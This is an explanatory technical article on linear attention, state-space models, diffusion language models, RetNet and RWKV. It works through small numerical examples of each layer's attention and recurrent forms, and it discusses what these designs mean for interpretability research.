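# Linear attention, state-space duality and the boundary of the transformer

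## What "transformer" and "non-transformer" refer to

A language model is a neural network that predicts text in small units called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 for machine translation. The transformer's characteristic component is attention, which lets the computation at one token draw directly on any other token in view. Attention's computation during training grows with the square of the text's length, and the memory it uses during generation grows with every token. Researchers have therefore developed layers that store information about earlier tokens in a fixed amount of memory. The best known are linear attention, the RWKV family, and state-space models such as Mamba and its successors. People commonly call models built from these layers "non-transformers".

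Calling these models "non-transformers" suggests that they differ more from transformers than their designs show. Some of their layers compute exactly the same function as a kind of attention, and most of the layers sit in a network that otherwise has a transformer's layout. This matters to researchers who study how trained models work internally, because they developed most of their methods on transformers. Those methods may fail on non-transformers if the word marks one deep boundary, but if it groups several smaller differences, researchers have to check each method against each difference.

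### The parts of a layer

A language model turns each token into a vector, usually a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of similar layers. In *Transformers are RNNs*, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) write a transformer layer as f(A(x) + x), where x is the whole sequence of vectors, A is attention, and f is usually a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. Any part that does this is called a *sequence mixer*.

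With normalisation included, the arrangement common today has two steps:

h′ = h + Mixer(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + FFN(Norm(h′))

The running vector h at each position is the *residual stream*. The mixer computes a vector from the stream and adds it to the stream, and the feed-forward network (FFN) then does the same. At any depth, the stream equals the original token vector plus everything the components have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a model's behaviour. It names this additive structure as one reason transformers lend themselves to analysis, since a researcher can split the stream into the contributions of single components.

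The feed-forward network multiplies a position's vector by a matrix that makes it much wider, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that restores the original width. It uses the same weights at every position. Barez and colleagues associate this network with transforming features and retrieving facts, and attention with routing information between tokens. Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size, which keeps the numbers in a workable range through many layers. It complicates the sum a little, because the rescaling depends on the whole vector. For a fixed input, though, most of its effect is multiplication by a single number, and analysts usually fold the rest into the neighbouring matrices.

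Linear attention keeps this layout. Katharopoulos and colleagues changed only A, replacing attention's exponential similarity with a plain product of transformed queries and keys, which allows recurrent computation. Barez and colleagues describe RWKV as also using a recurrence based on linear attention in place of self-attention. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows the layout of Meta's Llama transformers, alternating Mamba-3 mixers with Llama-style feed-forward networks, with normalisation before each.

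The original Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023) departs further from the transformer by merging the mixer and the feed-forward network into one block and stacking copies of it. It has no separate feed-forward networks, but it still has a residual stream. Later work tends to treat the mixer as a replaceable part. For instance, *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes both attention and state-space blocks as token-mixing operators, followed by the same position-by-position processing. On this view, a "non-transformer" is usually a transformer with a different mixer, and comparing the two means comparing what their mixers do.

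### Softmax attention and the recurrent state

At each token t, attention multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to obtain a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t. The product of a query and a key is a score for how well the two match. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. In a model that writes from left to right, a *causal mask* restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it. The weight of token s in the output at token t, and the output itself, are:

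w(t,s) = exp(q_t · k_s) / [exp(q_t · k_1) + … + exp(q_t · k_t)]

y_t = w(t,1) v_1 + … + w(t,t) v_t

Implementations normally divide each product by the square root of the key's dimension, a constant that could instead be absorbed into the queries. A layer runs several such computations in parallel with different matrices, and each computation is called an attention *head*.

Take three tokens with keys (1,0), (0,1) and (1,0), queries equal to the keys, and values 2, 1 and 6. At the third token the scores are 1, 0 and 1, and their exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 2.72. Dividing these by their sum gives weights of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, so the output is about 3.5. The first and third tokens get equal weight because they have the same key, and their values average 4. The second token does not match the query, but its weight is still positive because an exponential is never zero, so its value of 1 brings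 the output below 4.

To write a fourth token, the model needs a new query and the keys and values of all the previous tokens. Implementations store these keys and values in a *KV cache* instead of recomputing them. After a thousand tokens, each attention layer has a thousand entries in its cache, and the next token adds one more. Gu and Dao attribute both the effectiveness and the inefficiency of attention to the fact that it does not compress its context at all.

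A recurrent network does compress it. Such a network has an internal state of fixed size, changes the state at each token, and computes its output from the result. The basic form for the layers at issue here is:

S_t = a_t S_(t−1) + k_t v_t^T

y_t = S_t^T q_t

The product k_t v_t^T is a table with one row for each entry of the key and one column for each entry of the value. The *transition* a_t, a number or a matrix, determines how much of the old state remains. In the example, keys have length two and values are single numbers, so the state consists of two numbers regardless of how many tokens the model has processed. Memory and work per token stay constant, and the quality of the model depends on what the state retains.

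A *state-space model* (SSM) is a layer that updates and reads its recurrent state linearly, with coefficients that may depend on the input. In earlier SSMs for language, the coefficients were the same at every step. Gu and Dao made them functions of the current token, so a Mamba layer can retain one token and let another pass with little effect on the state.

### The order of writing is a separate question

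Writers also contrast diffusion language models with transformers, usually because they confuse how a model produces text with which sequence mixer it contains. An *autoregressive* model produces one token, appends it to the text, and repeats. A *diffusion* model starts from noise at many positions and refines all of them over several passes, which it learns to do by training to restore randomly corrupted text.

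Diffusion changes the order in which a language model writes text and can be used with a transformer, but it is easily mistaken for a different architecture. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* describes Mercury 2 as replacing the standard transformer architecture with a diffusion-based approach. Yet Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues (2025) had written in *Mercury*, Inception's paper on its first models of this line, that those models use the transformer architecture.

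All four combinations exist:

| | Attention as mixer | Recurrence as mixer |
|---|---|---|
| Token by token | Gemma 4 26B A4B | Mamba |
| Denoising many positions | DiffusionGemma | DiffuMamba |

The left-hand column is the clearest evidence that the questions are independent, because Google DeepMind made one of its entries from the other. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the team started with the trained weights of Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive transformer, and fine-tuned them to denoise, using less than a tenth of the tokens used to train the original model. DiffusionGemma starts from a block of 256 random tokens. At each pass it predicts every position in the block and, according to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, replaces any token whose probability is too low with a new random one. A block takes about twelve passes on average. The model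 then adds the finished block to its KV cache and starts the next, so it still generates blocks from left to right.

Within a block, every position can attend to every other, including later ones. The main difference in attention between the two ways of generating text is therefore the mask. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) isolates this difference in two transformers with the same layers and width, one with a causal mask and one without. DiffusionGemma also has a small component that feeds its earlier predictions back in, but its fine-tuned weights can still generate text token by token with only a minor loss of quality.

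For the lower right-hand cell, the evidence comes from smaller research models. In *DiffuMamba*, Singh, Ostapenko and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with different mixers. A recurrence runs in one direction, but denoising needs context from both sides, so each DiffuMamba block runs one Mamba-2 layer forwards and another backwards and adds their outputs. At the largest size, the average perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) on seven outside text collections was 55.1 with Mamba mixers and 55.4 with attention. At half a billion parameters, attention did better, with 61.3 against 66.0 for Mamba. The comparison is almost a pure swap of mixers, but the team also halved the expansion of the feed-forward networks in the Mamba versions to offset the larger mixers, and the Mamba models still had more parameters.

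Singh and colleagues noted that all diffusion language models at the time used transformer backbones. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, finds that transformers still dominate the field but notes that diffusion does not require any particular architecture. Conversely, Mamba, the standard example of a non-transformer, generates text one token at a time, as GPT models do.

### What interpretability researchers take from attention

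Attention computes weights that researchers can inspect. The weights w(t,s) form a square table with a row for each token that receives information and a column for each token that supplies it. In the three-token example, the last row is 0.42, 0.16, 0.42, which shows how much each value contributed. Tables for real heads often show a recognisable pattern, such as weight that always falls on the previous token. These tables have limits as explanations, and Barez and colleagues recount a debate over them that goes back to 2019. A weight shows how much of a value enters the output, but not what the value contains or how later layers use it. A recurrent layer in ordinary operation computes a succession of states instead of such a table.

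Attention is also used in the search for *circuits*. A circuit is a set of components in the network, and the connections between them, that together produce a particular behaviour. Heads are convenient units for this because each one adds a separate term to the residual stream.

The best-known circuit performs *induction*. Suppose a text contains the invented name "Tamsin Orrery" and later the word "Tamsin". A model with this circuit predicts "Orrery" next, although it cannot have learned the name in training. At "Orrery", one head copies the identity of the preceding token into the residual stream at that position, which then contains the information "comes after Tamsin". At the second "Tamsin", a head in a later layer has a query that matches this information, so it attends to "Orrery" and copies that token into the prediction.

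*Associative recall* is a test of behaviour. A model sees a series of key-value pairs, such as "b 4, m 7, r 2", then a key, "m", and must give its value, 7. Induction is one way to pass. Gu and Dao treat their induction task as an instance of associative recall, and Mamba, which has no attention heads, solved it on sequences of more than a million tokens. A correct answer therefore does not reveal the mechanism that produced it. Success on a small synthetic task also does not guarantee exact recall from a long, crowded text. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* points out that compressing the past into a fixed-size state can become a limit there.

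Researchers intervene on a model to find out which mechanism it uses. In *activation patching*, they run the model on one input and save its activations. They then run it on a second input that differs in some chosen respect, and replace one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output moves towards the answer for the first input, the activation carries information the answer depends on. For the invented name, one could save the first head's output at "Orrery" from a text in which another first name precedes it, and insert it into the original run. If the model then no longer predicts "Orrery" after "Tamsin", this would support the two-step account in a way that a picture of attention weights could not.

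Activation patching requires an activation to replace, but it does not require attention. Researchers can patch the residual stream of a Mamba model much as they would a transformer's. Patching inside the mixer is different because one state holds superimposed information from all earlier tokens, so a patch to that state may change many things at once.

### Two positions

Researchers disagree about how much of this work carries over. Barez and colleagues write that feature extraction, model editing and circuit discovery were developed specifically around the residual streams, feed-forward networks and attention of transformers. They add that state-space and recurrent models raise questions that earlier studies have not addressed, such as how a recurrent state stores information and how to trace causes through its updates. Their strongest statement, that many techniques "do not directly apply",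 is about diffusion models, most of which are transformers. For Mamba and RWKV, they report that researchers have adapted some tools "with varying success", and they leave open which findings depend on architecture. By contrast, Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, call transformers and state-space models "quite closely related" and prove that a large class of state-space layers and a large class of masked attention layers compute the same functions. They sought this connection to bring algorithms and hardware optimisations from transformers to state-space models, and they restrict it in a footnote to "certain flavors of attention". The form of attention they match with Mamba-2's layer has no softmax.

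## Linear attention as a recurrent network

Linear attention is the simplest layer that has two exact forms, one as attention and one as a recurrence. Katharopoulos and colleagues derived the two forms in 2020 by regrouping a sum. The regrouping fails for ordinary attention because the softmax puts each query and key inside the same exponential.

### From a similarity function to a state

Katharopoulos and colleagues first put a general similarity function, sim, in place of the exponential in softmax attention. For a text of N tokens with no causal mask, the output at token t is:

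y_t = [sim(q_t, k_1) v_1 + … + sim(q_t, k_N) v_N] / [sim(q_t, k_1) + … + sim(q_t, k_N)]

They require only that sim is never negative. The exponential satisfies this and gives softmax attention back, but many other functions satisfy it too. Suppose the similarity is a plain product of a transformed query and a transformed key:

sim(q, k) = φ(q) · φ(k)

The function φ is the *feature map*, which turns a query or key into a vector of fixed length. Now φ(q_t) appears in every term of the numerator, so it can move outside the sum:

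numerator = [φ(k_1) v_1^T + … + φ(k_N) v_N^T]^T φ(q_t)

The bracketed term doesn't depend on the query, so a program can compute it and the denominator's sum of transformed keys once, then reuse both for all N queries. If Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, this replaces (φ(Q) φ(K)^T) V with φ(Q) (φ(K)^T V), which avoids building the N × N matrix φ(Q) φ(K)^T.

With a causal mask, each sum stops at token t. The bracket then differs from token to token, but each new token only adds one term to it. Writing S_t for the bracket and z_t for the sum of transformed keys, and starting both at zero, gives:

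S_t = S_(t−1) + φ(k_t) v_t^T

z_t = z_(t−1) + φ(k_t)

y_t = S_t^T φ(q_t) / (z_t · φ(q_t))

This is the basic recurrence with a transition of 1 and with φ applied to the queries and keys. The vector z_t is the *normaliser*. It equals what the state would contain for one extra value entry that is always 1, so the same recurrence computes it. *MIRA* (2026), a paper on recurrent language models, stacks S_t and z_t into a single vector and shows that its transition is the identity matrix, so nothing in the state ever fades. It also notes that the normalised output is a ratio of two linear functions of the state. The state update is therefore linear but the output is not, so the layer is a state-space model in the strict sense only without the division.

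### The example worked both ways

Suppose φ leaves its input unchanged in the earlier three-token example. In the attention form, the third query has the same scores as before, 1, 0 and 1, so the unnormalised output is 1×2 + 0×1 + 1×6 = 8. Dividing by the sum of the scores, 2, gives 4.

The recurrent form reaches the same numbers without comparing the third query with any earlier key:

| Token | Key | Value | State S_t | Normaliser z_t | Output before division | Output after division |
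|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0) | 2 | (2,0) | (1,0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0,1) | 1 | (2,1) | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (1,0) | 6 | (8,1) | (2,1) | 8 | 4 |

At the third token, the query (1,0) selects the first entry of the state, 8, and the first entry of the normaliser, 2. The state keeps only the sum of the values 2 and 6, so values of 1 and 7 would have produced the same state, whereas a KV cache would store each value separately.

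The product of an unchanged query and key can be negative, and dividing by the sum of the scores may then not give an average of the values. If the second key were (−1,0), the third query's scores would be 1, −1 and 1, and the output would be 7 divided by 1, which is larger than any of the three values. With only the first two keys, the scores would sum to zero and the division would be impossible.

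Katharopoulos and colleagues avoided this with the feature map φ(x) = elu(x) + 1, applied to each entry separately. It equals x + 1 when x is positive and exp(x) otherwise, so every feature, and hence every score, is positive. They preferred it to setting negative entries to zero, because the gradient is then zero for those entries. In the example, this map turns (1,0) into (2,1) and (0,1) into (1,2). The third query's scores become 5, 4 and 5, and the output is 44/14, or about 3.1. The recurrent form gives the same 44 and 14 from a state of (17,10) and a normaliser of (5,4). Softmax attention gave 3.5, so the second token, which does not match the query, gets more weight under this map than under softmax.

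### What each form costs

Consider a linear attention head whose keys and values each have 64 entries, with a feature map such as elu(x) + 1 that also outputs 64 entries. Its state has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers and its normaliser has another 64, for a total of 4,160 however long the text is. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) gives the general count as n(d_v + 1), for n features and values of length d_v. A softmax head of the same width adds 128 numbers to its KV cache at every token, so its cache exceeds that total at the 33rd token and reaches 128,000 numbers after a thousand.

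For a head of width d, leaving out constant factors, the costs are:

| | Attention form | Recurrent form |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to process a training text of N tokens | N²d | Nd² |
| Operations to generate the token at position t | td | d² |
| Numbers kept in memory at position t | 2td | d² + d |

The left-hand column applies to both softmax attention and linear attention computed as attention. *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the causal mask sits between the two matrix products and prevents the regrouping that would save computation, so the masked attention form remains quadratic in the length of the text. The recurrent form needs fewer operations once the text is clearly longer than the head is wide.

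However, fewer operations do not guarantee a shorter running time. During training the whole text is available, so the attention form can process every position at once in large matrix multiplications. Yang and colleagues note that an Nvidia A100 performs such multiplications about 16 times faster on its specialised units than on its general ones. The recurrent form consists of many small updates that cannot use those units. *Transformer Quality in Linear Time* (2022) reports a considerable gap between the theoretical and actual speed of causal linear attention for this reason. To compute gradients for training, a simple implementation would also store the whole state at every token. Katharopoulos and colleagues derived the gradients as running sums too, one forwards through the text and one backwards, which avoids storing all those states.

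The usual solution now is to cut the text into chunks, compute the attention form within each chunk, and pass only the state from one chunk to the next. If the first two tokens of the example form a chunk, they leave the state (2,1). For the third token, the program adds 2 from that state to 6 from the token itself, which again gives 8. With chunks of C tokens, the computation grows roughly as NCd + Nd². Setting C = 1 gives the recurrent form, and C = N gives the attention form. Yang and colleagues wrote a chunked implementation that ran faster than FlashAttention-2, a highly optimised program for softmax attention, even on texts of about a thousand tokens.

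### The experiments of 2020

Katharopoulos and colleagues reported that their linear transformer generated images up to 4,000 times faster than a standard one. The model generates an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model generates text token by token. They tested it on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Prediction error is measured in bits per dimension, and lower is better.

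| | MNIST: error | MNIST: images per second | CIFAR-10: error | CIFAR-10: images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, recomputing all earlier pixels | 0.621 | 0.45 | 3.47 | 0.004 |
| Softmax with a KV cache | 0.621 | 7.56 | 3.47 | 0.32 |
| Linear attention | 0.644 | 142.8 | 3.40 | 17.85 |

The large figure compares the last row with the first, whose model kept no cache and repeated its work at every pixel. Linear attention was about 56 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 19 times faster on MNIST than the cached softmax model, which appears only in the paper's appendix. Much of that advantage came from linear attention's small state, which took so little memory that one GPU could generate 10,000 MNIST digits at once. When each model generated a single CIFAR-10 image on a GPU, linear attention took 61 seconds and cached softmax attention took 70.

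On CIFAR-10, the linear model had a lower error than the softmax model after each had trained for a week on one GPU. The linear model went through the data three times as often in that week, so the result only shows that it does better for the same training time. In speech recognition, where every model trained until it stopped improving, linear attention got 8.1% of speech sounds wrong and softmax attention 5.1%, although linear attention was about three times faster per pass through the data. A bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, got 10.9% wrong.

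None of these tests involved written language. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) compared standard and linear transformers on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With 40 million parameters, the standard transformer had a test perplexity of 34.1 and the linear one 38.3. With 90 million, the figures were 29.6 and 33.0.

### Interference between keys

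One reason for this gap is that a fixed-size state mixes values whose keys overlap. Suppose all keys have length one and φ changes nothing. Reading the unnormalised state with the key of token j gives:

S_t^T k_j = v_j + the sum over all other tokens i of (k_i · k_j) v_i

The first term is the value that the model stored under that key. The rest is interference, which disappears only if every other key is orthogonal to k_j, meaning that their dot product is zero. In the example, reading the final state (8,1) with the second token's key (0,1) returns exactly 1. If that key were (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with (1,0), the final state would be (8.6, 0.8), and reading it with the new key would give 5.8 instead of 1. Dividing by the normaliser reduces this to 2.6, still far from the stored value.

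Softmax attention does no better at first, returning 2.7 for the same query. But if the model learns to make the query ten times longer, the exponential magnifies the difference between the scores and the result drops to 1.1. In linear attention with this feature map, a longer query multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so the result stays at 2.6. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes the softmax as a retrieval function that can discriminate sharply among many stored items. *The Devil in Linear Transformer* (Qin, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared attention weights in trained models and found that standard transformers concentrated them on nearby tokens, while linear transformers often spread them across the whole text, even in early layers.

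A space with d dimensions can hold at most d mutually orthogonal keys, which suggests a limit on how many associations a state can store without error. Schlag and colleagues tested this by giving a model random key-value pairs, with each key occurring once, and then asking it for one of the values. They used keys with 64 entries and increased the number of pairs from 20 to 600. Linear attention with elu(x) + 1 began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Softmax attention did best, although it also had trouble converging above 500 pairs.

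A feature map can raise the limit by producing longer vectors. Schlag and colleagues designed one that multiplies entries two at a time and sets many of the results to zero, so that different keys can become orthogonal. Versions with 128, 256 and 384 features began to fail as the number of key-value pairs approached the number of features. *Quasi Linear Kernel Attention with Infinite Capacity* (2026) proves that the number of features bounds capacity for any finite feature map. Making every feature positive also works against orthogonality. Under elu(x) + 1, the orthogonal keys (1,0) and (0,1) have a score of 4. Since positive numbers cannot cancel, a model can only approach a score of zero by pushing features towards zero.

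### Dropping the normaliser

The normaliser makes the output a weighted average, but it also causes problems in training. Qin and colleagues bounded the size of the gradient of an attention weight with respect to a score. The bound is 1/4 for softmax attention and 1/(4s) for linear attention, where s is the score, so a score close to zero allows a very large gradient. Schlag and colleagues noted that positive features also make the normaliser grow with every token, which can cause instability on long texts.

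In tests by Qin and colleagues, removing the division without replacing it raised validation perplexity from 4.98 to 797. Perplexity fell to 4.94 when they rescaled each output vector to a standard size with RMSNorm, a common normalisation step that does not use the keys. This helps to reconcile the failure with other reports. Irie and Gershman call the original normaliser unnecessary in practice, and Yang and colleagues report that linear attention works well with no normaliser and no feature map. But the model still needs some way to control the size of its output. *ReGLA* (2025) removed the extra normalisation layer from a model whose feature map already kept the scores bounded, and found that training still needed the layer. It conjectures that the variance of the output otherwise depends on the length of the text.

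The denominator in softmax attention can also be replaced. Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, kept the exponentials but divided by the norm of the output vector instead of the sum of the exponentials. In language models of about 300 million parameters, trained on three text datasets, the loss closely followed that of standard softmax attention. The exponential is therefore a better candidate than the denominator for what linear attention lacks.

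Removing the normaliser matters more for interpreting attention weights than for performance. Each weight still gives the amount of the corresponding value that enters the output, but the weights need not sum to one, and some may be negative.

### Is every transformer layer a recurrent network?

Katharopoulos and colleagues concluded from their derivation that any transformer layer with causal masking is a recurrent network, since it takes an input, modifies an internal state and produces an output. They added that their equations cover even softmax attention "in theory".

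The claim is true under such a broad definition, because a KV cache is an internal state that each token modifies. The paper's appendix describes the cached softmax model as recurrent, with a state proportional to the length of the text. But the practical benefits of recurrence are constant memory and constant work per token, and these require a state of fixed size. The state in the paper's equations has a fixed size only if the feature map has finitely many features, and the paper states that the exponential needs infinitely many.

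The reason lies in the series for the exponential:

exp(q · k) = 1 + (q · k) + (q · k)²/2 + (q · k)³/6 + …

Each power of q · k can be written as a dot product of longer vectors. If q and k have d entries, (q · k)² is the dot product of two vectors with d² entries, one containing every pairwise product of the entries of q and the other containing the same for k. The n-th power needs vectors with dⁿ entries. *GatedFWA* (2025) joins the vectors for all the powers into one infinitely long feature vector that reproduces the exponential exactly. Mongaras and Larson instead treat each power as a separate recurrent network, so the numerator of softmax attention becomes an infinite sum of recurrent networks. Linear attention without a feature map is the network for the first power. In a head of width 64, its state has 4,096 numbers. The state for the second power has 262,144, for the third 16.8 million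 and for the fourth more than a billion.

A few terms of the series are enough when scores are small. In the example, the terms up to the second power give the tokens weights of 2.5, 1 and 2.5 and an output of 3.50, against 3.53 for the exact softmax. At a score of 10, the same terms add up to 61, while the exponential is about 22,000. A short series therefore fails when attention must sharply select one token, because such selection depends on large differences between scores.

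Attention can also use only the second power as the similarity, which gives a finite and exact state. Katharopoulos and colleagues estimate that this takes less computation than softmax attention when the text has more than d² tokens, or 4,096 for a head of width 64. However, it is a different kind of attention because it drops the exponential. The exponential needs an infinite feature map, but a separate proof is needed to rule out some other fixed-size state that could reproduce softmax attention.

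### Fast weights

Schlag and colleagues interpreted the same equations as a *fast weight programmer*, in which a slow network, whose weights stay fixed after training, changes the weights of a second, fast network as the input arrives. In linear attention, the matrices that produce queries, keys and values are the slow network. The state S_t is the weight matrix of the fast network, which takes the query as input and returns y_t. Each token adds k_t v_t^T to that matrix.

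The idea dates from the early 1990s. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, described two feed-forward networks, a slow one that learned to change the weights of a fast one. In the simplest design, the slow network needed one output for every fast weight. His alternative had one output for each unit at the start of a connection and one for each unit at its end, and changed each weight by the product of the two. These outputs correspond to today's keys and values. In one experiment, the network had to switch its output on at the first event B after an event A, however long the delay. With the product rule, it learned this within 800 time steps using only three fast weights. Schmidhuber also argued that storing information in weights could save space, since most networks have many more weights than units.

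The 1991 system must be changed before it matches linear attention exactly. Its experiments passed each updated weight through a squashing function that kept it between 0 and 1, and the fast network had no separate query or normaliser. Schlag and colleagues obtain the equivalence by removing the squashing function and adding a query. They also credit a 2016 paper by Ba and colleagues with connecting fast weights to attention earlier. Irie and Gershman find the same derivation in that paper, which appeared four years before the linear transformer.

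Researchers' descriptions of the method have changed more than its mathematics. *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992) presented it as an alternative to recurrent networks, while Katharopoulos and colleagues used nearly the same update to argue that transformers are recurrent networks.

A layer that writes to its state only by addition cannot replace a stored value. If the 6 in the example was meant to replace the 2 stored under the same key, the state holds 8 instead. This weakness showed when Schlag and colleagues carried the state of a linear transformer from one segment of WikiText-103 to the next instead of resetting it. Perplexity rose above 260, compared with 33.0 on the test set with limited context. Their remedy was the delta rule, which subtracts what the state holds under a key before writing the new value. A simpler remedy is to shrink the whole state slightly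 at every token.

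## Adding decay: RetNet, RWKV and gated linear attention

RetNet, the RWKV family and gated linear attention multiply the old state by a number below one before each addition, so that older tokens fade. RetNet fixes this number before training. RWKV versions 4 and 5 learn it during training and then keep it constant, while RWKV version 6 and gated linear attention compute a new one for each token.

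### Why a running sum fills up

Because overlapping keys interfere, Schlag and colleagues warn that linear attention may be over capacity once a text has more tokens than a key has entries. For a rough estimate of how the error grows, suppose the keys are random unit vectors with 64 entries, and the values are random numbers, positive as often as negative. The squared dot product of two such keys averages 1/64, so when a query reads one stored value, every other token adds interference with 1/64 of a value's variance. After 64 other tokens, the interference is typically as large as the value, and after 6,400 it is ten times as large.

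If each step multiplies the old state by 31/32, the variances form a geometric series whose sum never exceeds about 16/64, so the interference with the newest value levels off at about half that value's size, however long the text. But the stored values also shrink. After 22 tokens, a value has halved and is only as large as the interference. Yang and colleagues cite a hypothesis that the lack of decay partly causes linear attention's instability on long texts.

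Decay removes information according to its age, whether or not anything has replaced it. Other methods protect selected information. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) describes one of these, *LoLA*, which finds the key-value pairs that the state recalls poorly and keeps them in a small separate cache.

### RetNet

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Retentive Network*, introduced RetNet, a language model with a transformer's layout and a mixer that they call *retention*. With queries, keys and values as the rows of Q, K and V, its parallel form is:

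Retention = (Q K^T ⊙ D) V

D(t,s) = γ^(t−s) if s ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. D is a *decay mask*. Like a causal mask, it has zeros for later tokens, but its other entries shrink with the distance between tokens. In the three-token example with γ = 0.5, the last row of D is (0.25, 0.5, 1). The third query's scores are (1, 0, 1), so the weights are (0.25, 0, 1) and the output is 0.25×2 + 0×1 + 1×6 = 6.5.

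The recurrent form is the basic update with a transition of γ:

S_t = γ S_(t−1) + k_t v_t^T

y_t = S_t^T q_t

| Token | Key | Value | Old state after decay | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0) | 2 | (0,0) | (2,0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0,1) | 1 | (1,0) | (1,1) | 1 |
| 3 | (1,0) | 6 | (0.5,0.5) | (6.5,0.5) | 6.5 |

Without decay, the third output was 8. If the 6 was meant to replace the 2, decay brings the output closer to the correct answer of 6, but it also halves the second token's value, even though nothing replaced it.

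The chunkwise form combines the parallel and recurrent forms. If the first two tokens form a chunk, the state after that chunk is (1,1). For the third token, the model reads 1 from that state, multiplies it by 0.5 for the one step that has passed, and adds 6 from the token's own chunk. Sun and colleagues used chunks of 512 tokens when they measured training speed.

The RetNet paper derives retention from a recurrence in which a fixed matrix multiplies the state at every step. In suitable coordinates, such a matrix only shrinks and rotates separate parts of the state, and the learned matrices for queries and keys can absorb the change of coordinates. This leaves the decay and a rotation of each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. The product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends on the distance between their tokens, which gives the layer information about position.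 Many transformers use nearly the same rotation, called rotary position embedding. The example above sets the rotation to zero.

Each head has its own decay, which is the same in every layer and stays fixed during training. In the main experiments the decays ranged from 31/32 to 511/512, so a stored value halves after about 22 tokens in the fastest head and about 350 in the slowest. Because these different rates produce outputs of different sizes, RetNet rescales each head separately with GroupNorm, which replaces linear attention's normaliser. The layer then multiplies the result by a gate, a vector it computes from the current token.

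Some softmax transformers also use decay by distance. Yang and colleagues note that a fixed decay resembles ALiBi, which subtracts from each attention score a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, subtracting a fixed amount for each step of distance multiplies the attention weight, before normalization, by a fixed factor for each step.

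### RWKV version 4

RWKV began further from attention. Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *RWKV*, described version 4, whose name stands for receptance, weight, key and value. It works on each *channel*, meaning each entry of the layer's vectors, separately. Within one channel, the key k_i and value v_i of a token are single numbers, and the output at token t is a weighted average:

e(t,i) = exp(k_i − (t−1−i)w) for an earlier token i

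e(t,t) = exp(k_t + u) for the current token

wkv_t = [e(t,1) v_1 + … + e(t,t) v_t] / [e(t,1) + … + e(t,t)]

Each further step multiplies an earlier token's weight by exp(−w), so the learned number w sets the rate of decay. The learned bonus u raises or lowers only the current token's weight.

Take one channel with the values 2, 1 and 6, keys of zero, a decay factor of 0.5 and no bonus. At the third token the weights are 0.5, 1 and 1, and the output is 8/2.5 = 3.2. A bonus that doubles the current token's weight raises the output to 14/3.5 = 4. The recurrent form needs two running sums, one for the numerator and one for the denominator:

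a_t = exp(−w) a_(t−1) + exp(k_t) v_t

b_t = exp(−w) b_(t−1) + exp(k_t)

wkv_t = [a_(t−1) + exp(u + k_t) v_t] / [b_(t−1) + exp(u + k_t)]

RWKV version 4 resembles softmax attention more than RetNet does, because its weights are positive and sum to one. However, the exponent in softmax attention contains the product of the current query and an earlier key, whereas in RWKV it contains only the earlier key and the distance. The exponential therefore splits into exp(k_i), which the layer can store immediately, and a constant factor for every later step, so two numbers per channel are enough. This also means that a token with a high key gets a high weight at every later position, whatever the later tokens contain.

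The layer uses the current token mainly to gate the output. It computes a *receptance* r_t from the token, squashes r_t to between 0 and 1, and multiplies wkv_t by the result. This can let some channels through and block others, but unlike a query, it cannot pick out one earlier token within a channel.

Another departure is *token shift*. Before computing receptance, keys and values, the layer mixes each token's input with that of the token before it:

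x′_t = μ ⊙ x_t + (1 − μ) ⊙ x_(t−1)

The learned vector μ sets the proportions for each channel, and receptance, keys and values each have their own μ. RWKV also applies token shift in its counterpart of the feed-forward network, called *channel mixing*. Channel mixing therefore also carries information across one position per layer, and a researcher who treats it as acting on each position separately, like the feed-forward network in a standard transformer, would miss some of the information flow.

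In a trained model with 169 million parameters, Peng and colleagues found many decay factors close to zero in the first layer, which restricts those channels to very recent tokens. Several factors in the last layers were close or equal to one, so those channels keep information indefinitely. Part of this pattern comes from the factors' initial values rather than from training.

### RWKV versions 5 and 6

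Peng, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Eagle and Finch*, brought RWKV much closer to linear attention. Version 5, called Eagle, replaces the two numbers per channel with a 64 × 64 matrix for each head:

S_t = diag(w) S_(t−1) + k_t v_t^T

y_t = (S_(t−1) + diag(u) k_t v_t^T)^T r_t

Here w is a list of learned decay factors between 0 and 1, and diag(w) multiplies each row of the state by its own factor. The receptance r_t now acts as a query, so the weight of an earlier token is the dot product of r_t with that token's decayed key. Version 5 also drops the denominator and normalises each head's output instead, as RetNet does.

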